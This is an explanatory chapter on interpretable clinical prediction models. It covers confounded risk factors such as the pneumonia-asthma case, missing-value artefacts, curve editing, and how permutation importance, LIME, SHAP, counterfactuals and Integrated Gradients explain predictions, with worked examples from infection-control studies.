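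One of the models, which consisted of rules that a person could read, learned that pneumonia patients with a history of asthma were less likely to die than other patients. Caruana (2017), who had trained the project's neural network, describes in *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care* how the team took this rule to its doctors. The doctors considered asthma a serious danger in pneumonia, but they thought the pattern was probably real. People with asthma notice breathing trouble early and seek help sooner. Hospitals treat them as urgent cases and often send them straight to intensive care. This prompt and often intensive treatment lowered their risk of death below that of other patients.

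Asthma was therefore a good predictor of survival in the records. A hospital that used the prediction to send asthmatics home would remove the care that had lowered their risk. The doctors' explanation is convincing, but it is a clinical judgement, and neither of Caruana's accounts compares asthmatics who received intensive care with those who did not.

The neural network was the most accurate model, with an AUC of 0.86 on one of the project's datasets, compared with 0.77 for logistic regression. The team assumed that it had learned the asthma pattern too, since it had trained on the same kind of records. They knew several ways to repair it, such as retraining it without asthmatics, but they kept it out of use because they could not tell what else it had learned. Caruana and colleagues give the example of pregnant women, who might also receive aggressive treatment and so look safe to send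 home. The team chose logistic regression instead. It had learned the same thing about asthma, but they could correct it by changing a single weight.

A high AUC could not have resolved this question. The test patients came from the same hospitals as the training patients and had received the same care, so a model scored better on them if it rated asthmatics as low risk.

Twenty years later, the GA2M's graphs showed that the worry had been reasonable. Chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain also lowered the predicted risk of death, which nobody had noticed in the 1990s. Caruana and colleagues again suspected that early and aggressive treatment was the reason, and proposed removing or editing both terms if further investigation confirmed it.

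The team's reason for rejecting the neural network is weaker today. Liu and Yang (2026), in *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model through queries*, trained 8 models on data from a trial with 19,435 stroke patients and made 24 copies with one planted flaw each, such as reversing the effect of an established risk factor. They then had GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's large language model, examine all 32 models three times. They gave it only the models' predictions for patients it made up, and did not tell it that any flaws existed. It found the planted flaw in 69 of the 72 runs on flawed copies. A purpose-written script found all 24 flaws, but its developers knew which kinds to look for.

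The language model also reported many other problems. Of the 1,089 reports that a program could check, 60% failed. Most of the failed reports described steps that were in the model but too small to count, and 15% of all the checkable reports described something the model did not contain. A hospital can now search a black box for an asthma-like pattern, but its doctors would have to sort through a long list of possible problems.

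Whether the asthma term is a fault depends on how the model is used. Caruana points out that an insurer setting money aside for future care would want the term in the model, because asthmatics will go on receiving good treatment. Van Geloven and colleagues call this kind of estimate the risk "under current care". Another example is QRISK3, which British doctors use when deciding whether to prescribe cholesterol-lowering statins. Its developers ignored statins that people started during the ten years of follow-up, so a person may have a low score because similar people later took statins.

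### Missing values and treatment thresholds

The way staff keep records can also produce a risk factor. In the pneumonia data, most patients have a value of zero for blood urea nitrogen, a kidney test, because nobody measured it. The model lowers the predicted risk for these patients. Doctors tend not to order the test for patients who look healthy, so a zero mostly means that the doctor wasn't worried about the patient.

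*Missing Values and Imputation in Healthcare Data* (Chen, Tan and colleagues, 2023) reports that 91% of patients in the same dataset had a heart rate of zero and nobody had a rate between 38 and 125. Staff had apparently not recorded normal rates, and the dataset coded them as zero. An EBM trained on this data adds 0.22 to the log-odds of death for any heart rate in the empty range and subtracts 0.04 at zero. If the hospital began to record every heart rate, the model would give a patient with a healthy rate of 80 predicted odds of death about 30% higher than if the rate had been left blank, because the log-odds differ by 0.26 and e^0.26 is about 1.3.

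Chen and colleagues expect most other types of model to make the same mistake, because they estimate risk in the gap from the dangerous rates on either side. Earlier users of the data had not noticed the problem. It does not affect predictions for held-out patients from the same records, because none of them has a rate in that range either.

Developers often fill in missing values with the average of the recorded ones, which leaves a different trace. *Neural Additive Models* (2020) describes curves from intensive-care data in which the risk suddenly drops at the average, because many of the patients assigned that value were healthy in that respect. It also reports small dips in risk just above systolic blood pressures of 175, 200 and 225, and attributes them to treatments that doctors probably start at those round numbers. A reader who took such a dip literally would conclude that a pressure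 of 201 is safer than one of 199.

### Reading the weights in a *C. difficile* model

Antibiotics are an accepted cause of *C. difficile* infection, but a hospital cannot work out from the size of the association how many infections it would prevent by prescribing fewer of them. Mitchell, Keegan and colleagues (2024) explain why in *Importance of underlying mechanisms for interpreting relative risk of Clostridioides difficile infection*. A patient first picks up the bacterium and carries it without symptoms (colonisation), and may then fall ill. Antibiotics could make either step more likely. The researchers' simulated hospital reproduced the observed figures with anything from a 1.6-fold to a 13-fold increase in the rate of colonisation, paired with different effects on the second step. Usual hospital data cannot separate the two effects, and the predicted benefit of prescribing less depends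 on how large each one is. Earlier models that assumed antibiotics affect only the second step consistently predicted smaller benefits.

The timing of a drug course also matters. Some penicillin combinations disturb the gut bacteria but also suppress *C. difficile* while the patient takes them, so Mitchell and colleagues assume that the patient's risk rises when the course ends. If that is right, a feature for "on the drug today" could have a small weight and one for "finished it last week" a large one, and a pharmacist who looked only at current drugs would miss the higher risk.

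Researchers disagree about whether acid-suppressing drugs cause *C. difficile* infection. Hospital records often show more infections among patients who take them, and weaker stomach acid might help the bacterium survive. But these patients also tend to be older and sicker, and *C. difficile* spores can withstand acid. The model would give the drug a positive weight whether it causes infections or is just given more often to frail patients, so the weight cannot settle the dispute. The pharmacist can still stop the drug if the patient doesn't need it.

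Some drugs predict an infection because staff prescribe them when they already suspect it. Oral vancomycin and metronidazole both treat *C. difficile*, so if staff start one of them on suspicion, it will strongly predict a positive test even though it suppresses the bacterium. The two-day cut in the Michigan and Boston training records would miss cases where a doctor started the drug three days before ordering the test. An expert can look for this by comparing the dates of the first dose and the sample in a few dozen charts.

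The outcome has a similar weakness, because the hospital records infections only in patients it tests. Suppose 4% of patients on each of two wards are infected, but one ward tests every patient and the other tests only half. The recorded rates will be 4% and 2%, and a logistic regression will give the ward that tests everyone an extra 0.7 in log-odds. An analyst who sent the cleaning team there would be mistaking more thorough testing for a higher infection rate. Laxatives could mislead similarly, because they cause diarrhoea, which prompts a test, and a patient who was carrying the bacterium harmlessly may then test positive.

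### Showing expected treatment beside the risk

A doctor seeing a low score would want to know whether it assumes a treatment she might not give. *Boosting the interpretability of clinical risk scores with intervention predictions* (Loreaux, Seneviratne and colleagues, 2022) proposes displaying the risk of death alongside the treatments the patient will probably receive. In the asthma case, the screen might have shown a low risk of death together with a high chance of intensive care, which would have warned a doctor against sending the patient home.

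A neural network trained on 18,335 stays in intensive care condenses the first 24 hours of a patient's record into one set of numbers. From these it computes the probability of death in intensive care and the probabilities of 13 treatments, including transfusions, ventilation and vasopressors (drugs that raise blood pressure). Training minimises the sum of the errors on all 14 probabilities.

The main example is two men in their early eighties who had just had heart bypass surgery. Both had a predicted risk of death in the lowest tenth. Patient A was more likely to get diuretics, which remove excess fluid, while patient B was much more likely to need a transfusion, extra fluids and vasopressors. Patient B had the harder recovery, with a transfusion and vasopressors after his blood pressure fell. From the risk scores alone, the men would have seemed to need about the same attention.

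The treatment forecasts vary in quality, with an AUC of 0.90 for antibiotics but only 0.63 for ventilation, compared with 0.82 for death. More fundamentally, the network does not use the treatment probabilities to compute the risk. The display shows a doctor that patient B will probably get a transfusion, but not what his risk would be without one. Loreaux and colleagues chose the two patients as an illustration and left testing with clinicians to future work.

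Van Geloven and colleagues want models to predict a patient's risk both with and without treatment. Developers can do this with ordinary prediction methods if they have data from a randomised trial, but trials tend to be small and to exclude many kinds of patient. If they use hospital records instead, they have to assume that they have measured every important reason why some patients got the treatment and others did not. The records must also include both treated and untreated patients. Caruana told the North Carolina Medical Journal that if a hospital gives every patient with a certain heart condition a daily aspirin, no model can learn from its records what happens to such patients without aspirin.

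### From an objection to a repair

An expert who objects to a risk factor should start with the records behind it. *Expert-Augmented Machine Learning* (Gennatas, Friedman and colleagues, 2019) describes a procedure for this. The researchers trained a model on 24,508 intensive-care stays to produce 126 short rules, each describing a group of patients by a few features. Fifteen clinicians, taking about 41 minutes each on average, rated how risky each group was without seeing the death rates. The researchers then ranked the groups by the clinicians' ratings and by the real death rates, and investigated the rules where the two rankings differed most.

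One of these rules exposed a coding error. Patients on a breathing tube cannot speak, so staff could not assess them properly on the usual scale of consciousness. The database gave them the lowest possible score, which normally indicates deep unconsciousness. In a later version of the database, 19% of the patients with a tube died, compared with 28% of those who had low scores and no tube. The clinicians had correctly rated the risk for patients who really were unconscious, while the model accurately reflected data in which patients with a tube had the same low score.

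The best fix for an error like this is to correct the data and retrain the model. The developers can add a feature for the breathing tube, or recover the true heart rates if the hospital still has them. Often neither is possible, and the expert then has to change the model directly.

Deleting the misleading feature can leave the pattern in place through a correlated feature. In an invented example, a hospital treated 10,000 pneumonia patients, 1,000 of whom had asthma. Because they received intensive care, only 5% of the patients with asthma died, compared with 10% of the others. Inhalers made no difference to survival, but 900 of the patients with asthma used one, as did 500 patients with other lung diseases.

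| Model | Asthma weight | Inhaler weight | Risk: asthma and inhaler | Risk: inhaler only | Risk: neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | −0.75 | 0 | 5.0% | 10.0% | 10.0% |
| Asthma weight set to zero | 0 | 0 | 10.0% | 10.0% | 10.0% |
| Asthma removed, model retrained | none | −0.42 | 6.8% | 6.8% | 9.9% |

In the last row, the model can no longer distinguish the 900 asthmatics with inhalers from the 500 other users. Of these 1,400 patients, 45 + 50 = 95 died (6.8%), so inhaler use now predicts survival. Most asthmatics still look safer than average, and the 500 other inhaler users now look safer than they are. A reviewer who searches the model for "asthma" will find nothing wrong.

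Caruana therefore advises keeping such a feature during training and editing its term afterwards, as in the middle row. This is easy in a GA2M because every graph averages zero, so removing one does not shift the average score. The method is less reliable when features overlap. If the Michigan model has spread a drug's effect over the drug's code, ingredient and class, setting one of the three weights to zero removes only part of the effect. The 10% is also still the risk of an average patient, and the risk of an asthmatic whom the hospital sends home is probably higher.

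When only part of a curve is wrong, the expert can redraw that part. Chen and colleagues did this for heart rate by lowering the line between 38 and 125 to about the level the model had learned for zero. They argue that such an edit can improve accuracy on the patients who will use the model, because the training data misrepresent them. But they had no recorded normal heart rates to test the edit on, so the new line is an assumption.

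Experts can also force a curve to only rise or only fall. *Fast and Interpretable Mortality Risk Scores for Critical Care Patients* (2023) suggests these monotonicity constraints for cases where noise makes a model contradict medical knowledge. Its method also produces many different scores, so users can choose the one that best fits what they know. Another approach is to favour known risk factors during training, as the EYE penalty does. A monotonicity constraint does harm if the true relationship changes direction. In the stroke trial that Liu and Yang used, patients with very low and very high blood pressure both did worse, and a curve that could only rise would have hidden the danger of very low blood pressure.

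If no repair is good enough, the hospital can limit what it uses the model for. Van Geloven and colleagues suggest using it to plan care and support patients psychologically, which doesn't involve choosing a treatment that would change the risk. They cite a review of 58 prediction studies on patients connected to a heart-lung machine. Eleven of the studies were meant to help doctors decide whether to start that treatment, but all 58 used data only from patients who had received it.

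### Editing curves in GAM Changer

Until recently, an expert needed a programmer to redraw a curve. *Interpretability, Then What?* (Wang, Kale and colleagues, 2022) presents GAM Changer, a free browser-based tool that lets a doctor edit an additive model with a mouse. After selecting part of a curve, the doctor can drag it up or down, flatten it, replace it with a straight line or set it to zero. The tool can also change the selected part as little as possible so that it never falls. For example, if three neighbouring steps have the values 0.1, 0.3 and 0.2 and contain equal numbers of patients, the tool changes them to 0.1, 0.25 and 0.25.

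After each edit, the tool recalculates the model's accuracy for all patients and for those in the selected range. It also shows how the affected patients differ from the rest. Every edit goes into a log, where the user can explain it or undo it later.

In one case study, a doctor edited a model of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, trained on data from 26,564 children. The model's risk curve for body temperature dipped slightly between 103 and 104°F. The doctor suspected that the dip came from staff delaying treatment to see whether fever medicine worked, and flattened it so that the model would not underestimate the risk for children in that range. The doctor left the curve for breathing rate unchanged, although risk barely rose over a range of moderately fast breathing. Such breathing is common in children with asthma or bronchiolitis who do not need sepsis treatment, so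 the flat stretch was probably useful.

The label in this model was whether a child had received treatment for sepsis, so the curves reflect doctors' past decisions as well as illness, even after smoothing.

The team also edited a version of the pneumonia model. They set the asthma term to zero, which Wang and colleagues call a conservative first step, and raised the age curve above 100 to the level for slightly younger patients. The second edit affected 28 of the 5,000 patients loaded into the tool. Accuracy fell by 0.0004 because the model now wrongly predicted that two patients would die. The tool also showed that the affected patients were disproportionately women, who live longer on average.

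These accuracy figures can reveal an accidental edit that ruins the model, but not whether a deliberate edit was right. The test patients come from the same records as the training patients, so removing a true but dangerous pattern such as the asthma effect should make the model look slightly worse. Wang and colleagues acknowledge this limit and say that edited models need testing in the setting where people will use them. They planned to follow the sepsis model's performance in a large hospital.

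They also tried the tool on seven data scientists, who edited a model of whether borrowers repay their loans. All seven gave it the top rating for enjoyment, but they disagreed on what to change. The model lowered the score of people with almost no debt, and five of the seven thought this made sense, since such people may have little experience with loans. Two of the five raised the score anyway, one of them to avoid punishing people for having no debt. Another participant worried that anyone in charge of a model could use the tool to add whatever relationship they liked. The log would record such an edit but not prevent it.

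### When the expert is wrong

The clinicians in the study by Gennatas and colleagues overestimated the risk for patients over 80 who were otherwise in fairly good condition. They also underestimated the danger of high blood urea nitrogen and high bilirubin (a sign of liver trouble), although earlier research had linked both to death. Editing the model to match their ratings would have made its predictions worse for these patients.

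The researchers measured this trade-off by removing rules in stages, starting with those the clinicians disagreed with most. Every removal lowered performance on the original data. Dropping the most disputed rules improved performance on recoded records of the same patients and on new patients from the following four years, but performance fell again when the researchers kept only the 53 rules with the closest agreement. Strong disagreement between a doctor and the model often reflected a fault in the data, while the model was sometimes right when the disagreement was milder. These results come from a single hospital, so the best cut-off could be quite different elsewhere.

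A persistent pattern can still be misleading. The over-80s in the data might have a low death rate because doctors mostly admit the fitter ones to intensive care. If so, the clinicians were wrong about these patients but could still be right about people over 80 in general.

The opposite mistake is to treat every surprising curve as a discovery. Liu and Yang collected 601 unexpected relationships that the language model had read from their unaltered stroke models, and tested each on patients who joined the trial later. Only 11% held up, little better than the 6% for random pairs of features with random directions. A conventional statistical scan produced a shorter list of its strongest candidates, and 28% of those held up. When the researchers first discarded the relationships that the training data did not clearly support, 33% of the rest held up, about the same as the 30% for the scan.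 The test required a clear result in the later patients, so some of the failures may be real but weak effects.

Before changing an odd weight in a *C. difficile* model, an expert can do the same check and see whether the pattern also appears in the following year's patients. If it does not, it was probably noise, and smoothing it away does little harm. If it does, the expert needs a reason to remove it, such as a treatment or testing habit that someone can find in the charts.

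Doctors often prefer to raise a doubtful risk to be safe, as the doctor did with the sepsis model. That makes sense when a missed case may be fatal and a false alarm leads to a second look, but less so for a *C. difficile* model in which one alert in 38 is correct. There, each upward edit adds false alarms, and some of those could leave a patient without a necessary antibiotic.

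## Explanations added to models that cannot be read

An expert can zero a weight or redraw a curve only if the model has weights or curves she can see. XGBoost and other black boxes do not have these. A hospital that uses a black box can still offer its staff a post hoc explanation of the model's output, which a separate method produces after training. Most of these methods change the model's inputs and record how the output changes, without using the model's internals.

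The common methods ask different questions, so they can give different numbers for the same patient even when every calculation is right.

### Permutation importance

Permutation importance measures how much a model's accuracy depends on a feature. An analyst first computes the model's AUC on held-out patients. She then shuffles one column, such as age, so that each patient gets another patient's age and keeps the rest of the record. She runs the same trained model on the shuffled data, and the drop in AUC is the importance of age. Because the shuffle is random, she repeats it several times and averages the drops.

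Suppose a *C. difficile* model's AUC falls from 0.78 to 0.74 when an analyst shuffles the history of earlier infection, or to 0.77 when she shuffles age instead. The model relies more on history than on age, but she does not learn whether older patients get higher or lower scores, or why the model flagged a particular patient. Permutation importance is a global explanation, so it is more useful to her or to a hospital committee than to a doctor at the bedside.

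Shuffling one feature at a time can understate the importance of features that overlap. If the analyst shuffles only one of the Michigan model's three columns for a drug, the other two still carry the information and the AUC may hardly change, even if the drug matters a good deal. She can avoid this by shuffling the three columns together. Shuffling also creates impossible patients, such as an 80-year-old on the obstetric ward, and the model has no data on patients like these to base its predictions on.

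A feature's importance also depends on which model the hospital trained. Fisher, Rudin and Dominici (2018), in *All Models are Wrong, but Many are Useful*, point out that a feature may be important to one accurate model and unimportant to another. They propose reporting the range of importance across all the well-performing models of a given type. If the range for a drug starts at zero, some accurate model does not need the drug as an input, and the analyst should not conclude from one ranking that it is essential for prediction. Fisher and her colleagues also applied the method to criminal records from Broward County to study how far models that predict reoffending rely on sex and race, and they suggest that the range can be informative even about a secret commercial model.

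### LIME and the neighbourhood of one patient

A doctor usually wants to know about a single patient. LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations) answers with a surrogate, a simple model that imitates the black box for records similar to that patient's. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, describe the procedure, which for a patient record would go as follows:

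1. Rewrite the record as a list of yes-or-no items that a person can understand, such as "on an antibiotic".
2. Make many altered copies of the record, each with a random selection of the items switched off.
3. Run the black box on every copy and note the predicted risk.
4. Give each copy a weight that shrinks with its distance from the real record.
5. Fit a linear model with only a few features to the weighted copies.

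If *f* is the black box, *g* the linear model, *z* an altered record and *z*′ its list of yes-or-no items, the last step makes this sum as small as possible:

Σ π(*z*) (*f*(*z*) − *g*(*z*′))², with π(*z*) = exp(−*D*²/σ²)

*D* is the distance between the copy and the real record, and σ sets how quickly the weights shrink as *D* grows. The result is a short list of features with a number for each. In one illustration, sneezing and a headache count towards a prediction of flu, while the absence of fatigue counts against it.

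An invented black box for *C. difficile* has two features and predicts these risks:

| | Short stay | Long stay |
|---|---|---|
| No antibiotic | 2% | 3% |
| Antibiotic | 4% | 9% |

The patient has both factors, so her risk is 9%. Suppose LIME's sample contains all four combinations equally often, and a copy with one item switched off gets half the weight of the real record. The formula then gives the copy with both switched off a weight of about 0.06. The best-fitting linear model is

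risk = −1.0 + 5.4 (if on an antibiotic) + 4.4 (if a long stay)

in percentage points. It predicts 8.8% for the patient, which is close to 9%. For someone with neither factor it predicts −1%, which is impossible, but LIME tries to be right only near the patient.

The numbers for the antibiotic and the stay depend on the width σ. If σ is very large, all four combinations count equally and the numbers become 4 and 3. If σ is very small, they approach 6 and 5. The black box is the same each time, and the developer cannot determine from the hospital's data which width to use.

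LIME can expose faults in a model that scores well on accuracy. Ribeiro and colleagues trained a classifier to tell messages about Christianity from messages about atheism, and it was right on 94% of held-out messages. LIME showed that it relied on words from the message headers, such as "Posting" and "Host". "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training messages, and 99% of those were in the atheism group. Anyone who read the explanation could see that the classifier would fail on messages from other sources.

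If the black box's predictions are strongly nonlinear even for cases close to the patient's, no linear surrogate will fit them well. Ribeiro and colleagues suggest measuring the fit on the altered copies and showing the result to the user.

### Dividing up a prediction with SHAP

*A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) introduced SHAP (Shapley Additive Explanations), which divides the difference between the patient's prediction and a reference prediction among the features. Each feature's share is its attribution. The attributions and the reference prediction add up to the patient's prediction, whereas LIME's numbers are not guaranteed to add up to it.

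The rule for dividing comes from game theory, where the Shapley value splits the winnings of a team among its players. Let *F* be the set of all features, and let *v*(*S*) be the prediction when only the features in the set *S* are known. The attribution of feature *i* is

φᵢ = Σ [ |*S*|! (|*F*| − |*S*| − 1)! / |*F*|! ] × [ *v*(*S* ∪ {*i*}) − *v*(*S*) ]

where the sum runs over every set *S* that leaves out *i*. The second bracket is the change in the prediction when feature *i* joins the features in *S*. The first is the share of all possible orderings in which exactly those features come before *i*. The attribution is therefore the average change that a feature makes when features join one at a time, over every order in which they could join.

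With two features there are only two orders. Take as reference a patient with neither factor, whose risk is 2%.

| Order | Change from the antibiotic | Change from the long stay |
|---|---|---|
| Antibiotic first | 2% to 4%: +2 | 4% to 9%: +5 |
| Long stay first | 3% to 9%: +6 | 2% to 3%: +1 |
| Average | +4 | +3 |

The reference and the attributions add up to the prediction, 2 + 4 + 3 = 9. In general,

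*f*(*x*) = φ₀ + φ₁ + φ₂ + … + φₙ

where φ₀ is the reference prediction. Lundberg and Lee call this property local accuracy, and other writers call it additivity.

The two numbers don't show that the antibiotic and the long stay interact. Alone, the antibiotic adds 2 points and the long stay adds 1. The other 4 points appear only when a patient has both, and SHAP assigns half of them to each. A doctor who sees "antibiotic: +4" can't tell that most of the drug's effect on this score depends on the long stay.

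Lundberg and Lee proved that Shapley values are the only additive attributions with local accuracy, missingness and consistency. Missingness means that an absent feature gets an attribution of zero. Consistency means that if a model changes so that a feature contributes at least as much as before in every combination, that feature's attribution does not fall. They also found the weights that make LIME's regression return Shapley values once its complexity penalty is removed. These weights are largest for copies with nearly all or nearly none of the features switched on, whereas LIME's usual weights are largest for copies that resemble the patient.

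### The reference population and the missing features

If the reference is instead a patient with a short stay who is already on the antibiotic, the reference risk is 4%. The antibiotic's attribution is then 0, because both patients are on it, and the long stay gets all 5 points. The prediction is still 9%, but the attributions now explain why her risk is higher than that of another patient on the drug, rather than that of a patient with neither factor. A pharmacist who saw the zero without knowing the reference might conclude that the drug made no difference to the score.

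In practice the reference is usually a group of patients, and φ₀ is their average prediction. The developer has to choose the group, which could be the patients in the training data, all current inpatients or one ward. If the reference is a ward where nearly everybody takes antibiotics, the attribution for antibiotics will be close to zero for patients who take them.

Using a group raises another problem. To compute *v*(*S*), the method needs a prediction from only some of the features, but most models need all of them, so the method must fill in the missing values. Suppose the reference group is 100 patients, of whom 50 have neither factor, 10 have only the antibiotic, 10 have only the long stay and 30 have both. Their average risk is 4.4%. SHAP must compute a prediction for a patient who is on the antibiotic and whose length of stay is unknown.

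It can fill in the stay independently, by drawing it from all 100 patients. Of these, 40% have a long stay, so the prediction is 0.6 × 4 + 0.4 × 9 = 6.0%. It can also fill in the stay conditionally, by drawing it only from the 40 patients on the antibiotic. Of those, 75% have a long stay, so the prediction is 0.25 × 4 + 0.75 × 9 = 7.75%. Repeating the calculation for the long stay gives the last two rows of this table.

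| Reference | Reference risk | Antibiotic | Long stay | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patient with neither factor | 2.0% | +4.0 | +3.0 | 9% |
| Patient on the antibiotic, short stay | 4.0% | 0 | +5.0 | 9% |
| 100 patients, filled in independently | 4.4% | +2.6 | +2.0 | 9% |
| 100 patients, filled in conditionally | 4.4% | +2.4 | +2.2 | 9% |

The two ways of filling in give similar results here, but they can differ on whether the model uses a feature at all. Suppose another model uses only the antibiotic and predicts 6% with it and 2% without. Half of the patients take the drug, and the records show a pharmacist's review for exactly those patients. With independent filling, a patient on the drug gets +2 for the antibiotic and 0 for the review. With conditional filling, she gets +1 for each, because the review alone is enough to infer that she takes the drug. The second answer would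 mislead a reviewer who wanted to know what the model uses. An analyst who wanted to know what can be inferred about a patient's predicted risk from each entry in the record might prefer it.

Independent filling, like shuffling, runs the model on combinations of values that no real patient has. The model's predictions for these combinations are guesses, like the predictions for normal heart rates in the pneumonia data, and the display does not show when an attribution depends on them.

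Lundberg and Lee defined SHAP with conditional filling and offered independent filling as a simpler approximation. Their proof that the attributions are unique does not settle which kind of filling to use. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) points out that the theorem applies only after someone has chosen the function *v*. Two hospitals that chose differently could both report "the SHAP values" of the same model for the same patient and show different numbers.

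For a readable model, SHAP adds little except the comparison with the average. In a logistic regression with independent filling, a feature's attribution in log-odds is its weight times the difference between the patient's value and the average value. In the earlier three-feature model, taking an antibiotic has a weight of +1.1. If 40% of patients take one, a patient on the drug gets 1.1 × (1 − 0.4) = +0.66, and a patient who isn't gets 1.1 × (0 − 0.4) = −0.44. A SHAP display can therefore list "no antibiotic" among the reasons for a low score, which looks odd to a doctor used to lists of things that patients have.

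The exact formula needs the prediction for every set of features, and the number of sets doubles with each added feature. Developers therefore sample the sets or use a faster method for a particular type of model, such as TreeSHAP for collections of trees. They can also average the sizes of a feature's attributions over many patients to rank features globally. This ranking can differ from permutation importance. If a model has learned a chance pattern in the training data, the feature may change many predictions, and so rank high by SHAP, even though shuffling its values among new patients does not reduce accuracy.

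### Counterfactual explanations

A counterfactual explanation describes a change to the inputs that would have led to a different output. In *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017) proposed such explanations to help people understand automated decisions, contest them and get a different result in future. A program finds one by searching for the record closest to the patient's own for which the prediction falls on the other side of the threshold. The developer must define "closest" and will normally rule out changes to features such as age.

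Suppose the hospital in the invented example raises an alert at 5%. The patient's risk is 9%, but it would be 3% without the antibiotic or 4% with a short stay, so either change alone would bring her below the threshold. The counterfactual therefore attributes 6 points to the antibiotic, compared with 4 in SHAP and 5.4 in LIME. All three numbers are correct for this model, but they are calculated differently. The counterfactual removes the drug and leaves everything else about the patient unchanged, SHAP averages the drug's effect over the different orders in which the factors could be added, and LIME fits a line through the neighbouring records.

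"Her risk would fall below the threshold without this drug" is an accurate statement about the model but a poor guide to treatment. The 3% reflects past patients who had a long stay and no antibiotic, many of whom probably had no infection to treat. If she is taking the drug for pneumonia and her doctor stops it today, she will still have pneumonia, and the doses she has already taken may still raise her risk. Her temperature and white blood cell count may also change, but the calculation holds every other feature fixed. The model predicts only *C. difficile*, so the 3% does not include the danger of leaving pneumonia untreated.

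A counterfactual can describe a model correctly without being good advice. The pneumonia model from the 1990s, for example, would predict a lower risk of death for a patient if she had asthma.

The usual wording of counterfactual explanations makes it easier to confuse a change in the model's output with the effect of a treatment. *Ethical and Explainable AI in Reusable MLOps Pipelines* (2026) describes a pilot study in which ten clinicians each reviewed three patient cases with several kinds of explanation, and gives this example of a counterfactual from the study: "Reducing cholesterol by 40 mg/dL would decrease risk by 15%." A doctor would naturally read that as the effect of a treatment. It would be safer to write that the model gives a 15% lower risk to a patient whose record is the same except that cholesterol is 40 mg/dL lower.

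Attributions can lead to the same mistake, as Zhang, Xu and Smith (2026) warn in *Ten key considerations for developing interpretable risk prediction models*. They discuss a model of *E. coli* infection trained on the records of 52,554 intensive-care patients, 7.9% of whom had the infection. SHAP ranked sedative use among the model's five most influential features, along with gender, age, sepsis and potassium level. Sedative use may only indicate that a patient is on a ventilator, so the ranking is no reason to withhold sedatives.

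Counterfactuals are more useful for contesting an alert. If the ward pharmacist finds that a doctor ordered the antibiotic but nobody gave it, the counterfactual immediately shows that correcting the record would lower the score to 3% and remove the alert.

### Predicting antibiotic resistance with SHAP

Doctors often have to choose an antibiotic before the laboratory can report which drugs will work. In *Informing antimicrobial stewardship with explainable AI*, Cavallaro, Moran and colleagues (2023) built models to predict resistance from the records of 5,190 admissions to a Birmingham hospital trust between 2010 and 2016. All the patients had one of three types of bacteria in their blood or urine. The researchers trained a separate XGBoost model for each of four antibiotics, using 125 features describing the patient, the admission, earlier drugs and earlier laboratory results. The AUC was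 0.78 for co-amoxiclav, 0.87 for ciprofloxacin, 0.99 for meropenem and 0.79 for piperacillin/tazobactam. The researchers suggest that the AUC for meropenem was so high because the data included many repeated admissions of patients with cystic fibrosis, whose resistance is easy to predict.

TreeSHAP divided each prediction among the features in log-odds. On that scale, the shares in the invented *C. difficile* example would be 0.94 and 0.64 instead of 4 and 3 points. The display has a row of dots for each feature, with one dot per admission. A dot's horizontal position shows the feature's share of the prediction for that admission. In a drug's row, a dot is red if the patient received the drug. If all the red dots in that row lie to the right of zero, the drug raised the predicted resistance of everyone who took it.

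Earlier laboratory results had the largest attributions. Past resistance to a drug strongly predicted current resistance to the same drug. When Cavallaro and colleagues removed the past resistance results, the AUC for co-amoxiclav fell from 0.78 to 0.63. Past treatment with ciprofloxacin added between 0.2 and 0.7 to the log-odds of ciprofloxacin resistance, which multiplies the odds by 1.2 to 2. Cystic fibrosis raised the predicted resistance to ciprofloxacin and meropenem more than any other illness did.

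Patients who were on co-amoxiclav during the current stay had a lower predicted resistance to it, the opposite of what would be expected. Cavallaro and colleagues think doctors may have prescribed the drug only after ruling out resistance, in which case the prescription depended on the result the model was supposed to predict. When they reran the models with only the information available at admission, no AUC fell by more than 0.02.

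The paper is less careful about cefotaxime. Patients who had received it during an earlier admission had a lower predicted resistance to co-amoxiclav, and the paper suggests that co-amoxiclav might be a "secure choice" for them. The attribution averaged −0.28 among these patients, which lowers the risk only from the overall resistance rate of 37% to about 30%. A doctor can reasonably use the predicted resistance to choose a drug, since today's prescription does not change whether the bacteria are already resistant. But she should use the whole prediction, because the patient's other features may raise the predicted risk by more than earlier cefotaxime use lowers it.

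The benefit to patients is still an estimate from old records. In 34% of the co-amoxiclav prescriptions, the bacteria were resistant. If doctors had withheld the drug from the patients with the highest predicted resistance, the figure would have been 17%. They would have had to find another drug for all of those patients, including 217 for whom co-amoxiclav would have worked.

### Carbapenemase-producing bacteria in an Irish hospital

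Carbapenemase-producing Enterobacterales (CPE) are bacteria that resist many antibiotics. In *Explainable AI for Infection Prevention and Control*, Pham, Mai and colleagues (2025) tried to predict which patients in an Irish hospital would test positive for CPE. They used almost a million daily bed records from January 2018 to February 2022, and included adults who stayed at least 48 hours and had been admitted before. Most of the positive results came from routine screening, so they mainly show that a patient carried the bacteria, whether or not the patient was ill.

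The features covered the patient's background, diagnoses, earlier stays and contacts inside the hospital. The researchers counted two patients as in contact if they were on the same ward on the same day, and used these contacts to calculate how central each ward was in the network. TabTransformer, a neural network, had the highest AUC at 0.781, compared with 0.755 for XGBoost. CPE-positive cases made up only 0.2% of the recorded episodes, and the results varied too much between training runs for that difference to mean much.

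The explanation method was Integrated Gradients, which suits neural networks because it uses the slope of the output. It moves in a straight line from a baseline record to the patient's record and averages the slope for each feature along the way. The attribution is that average multiplied by the feature's total change. It can be tried on a smooth version of the invented *C. difficile* model,

risk = 2 + 2*a* + *s* + 4*as*

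where *a* (antibiotic) and *s* (long stay) can take any value from 0 to 1. Along the path from neither factor to both, the slope for the antibiotic rises from 2 to 6 and averages 4. The slope for the stay rises from 1 to 5 and averages 3. In this case the result is the same as SHAP's, although with more complicated models the two methods can differ.

The top features in Pham and colleagues' ranking were the patient's area of residence, the admission ward, the ward's centrality in the contact network, and the amount of earlier hospital care, such as number of readmissions and total time in hospital. Several of these match known risk factors for CPE. An infection-control team could investigate a ward that ranks high, but the ranking doesn't show which wards or areas raise the predicted risk. Pham and colleagues also caution against reading the patterns as causes.

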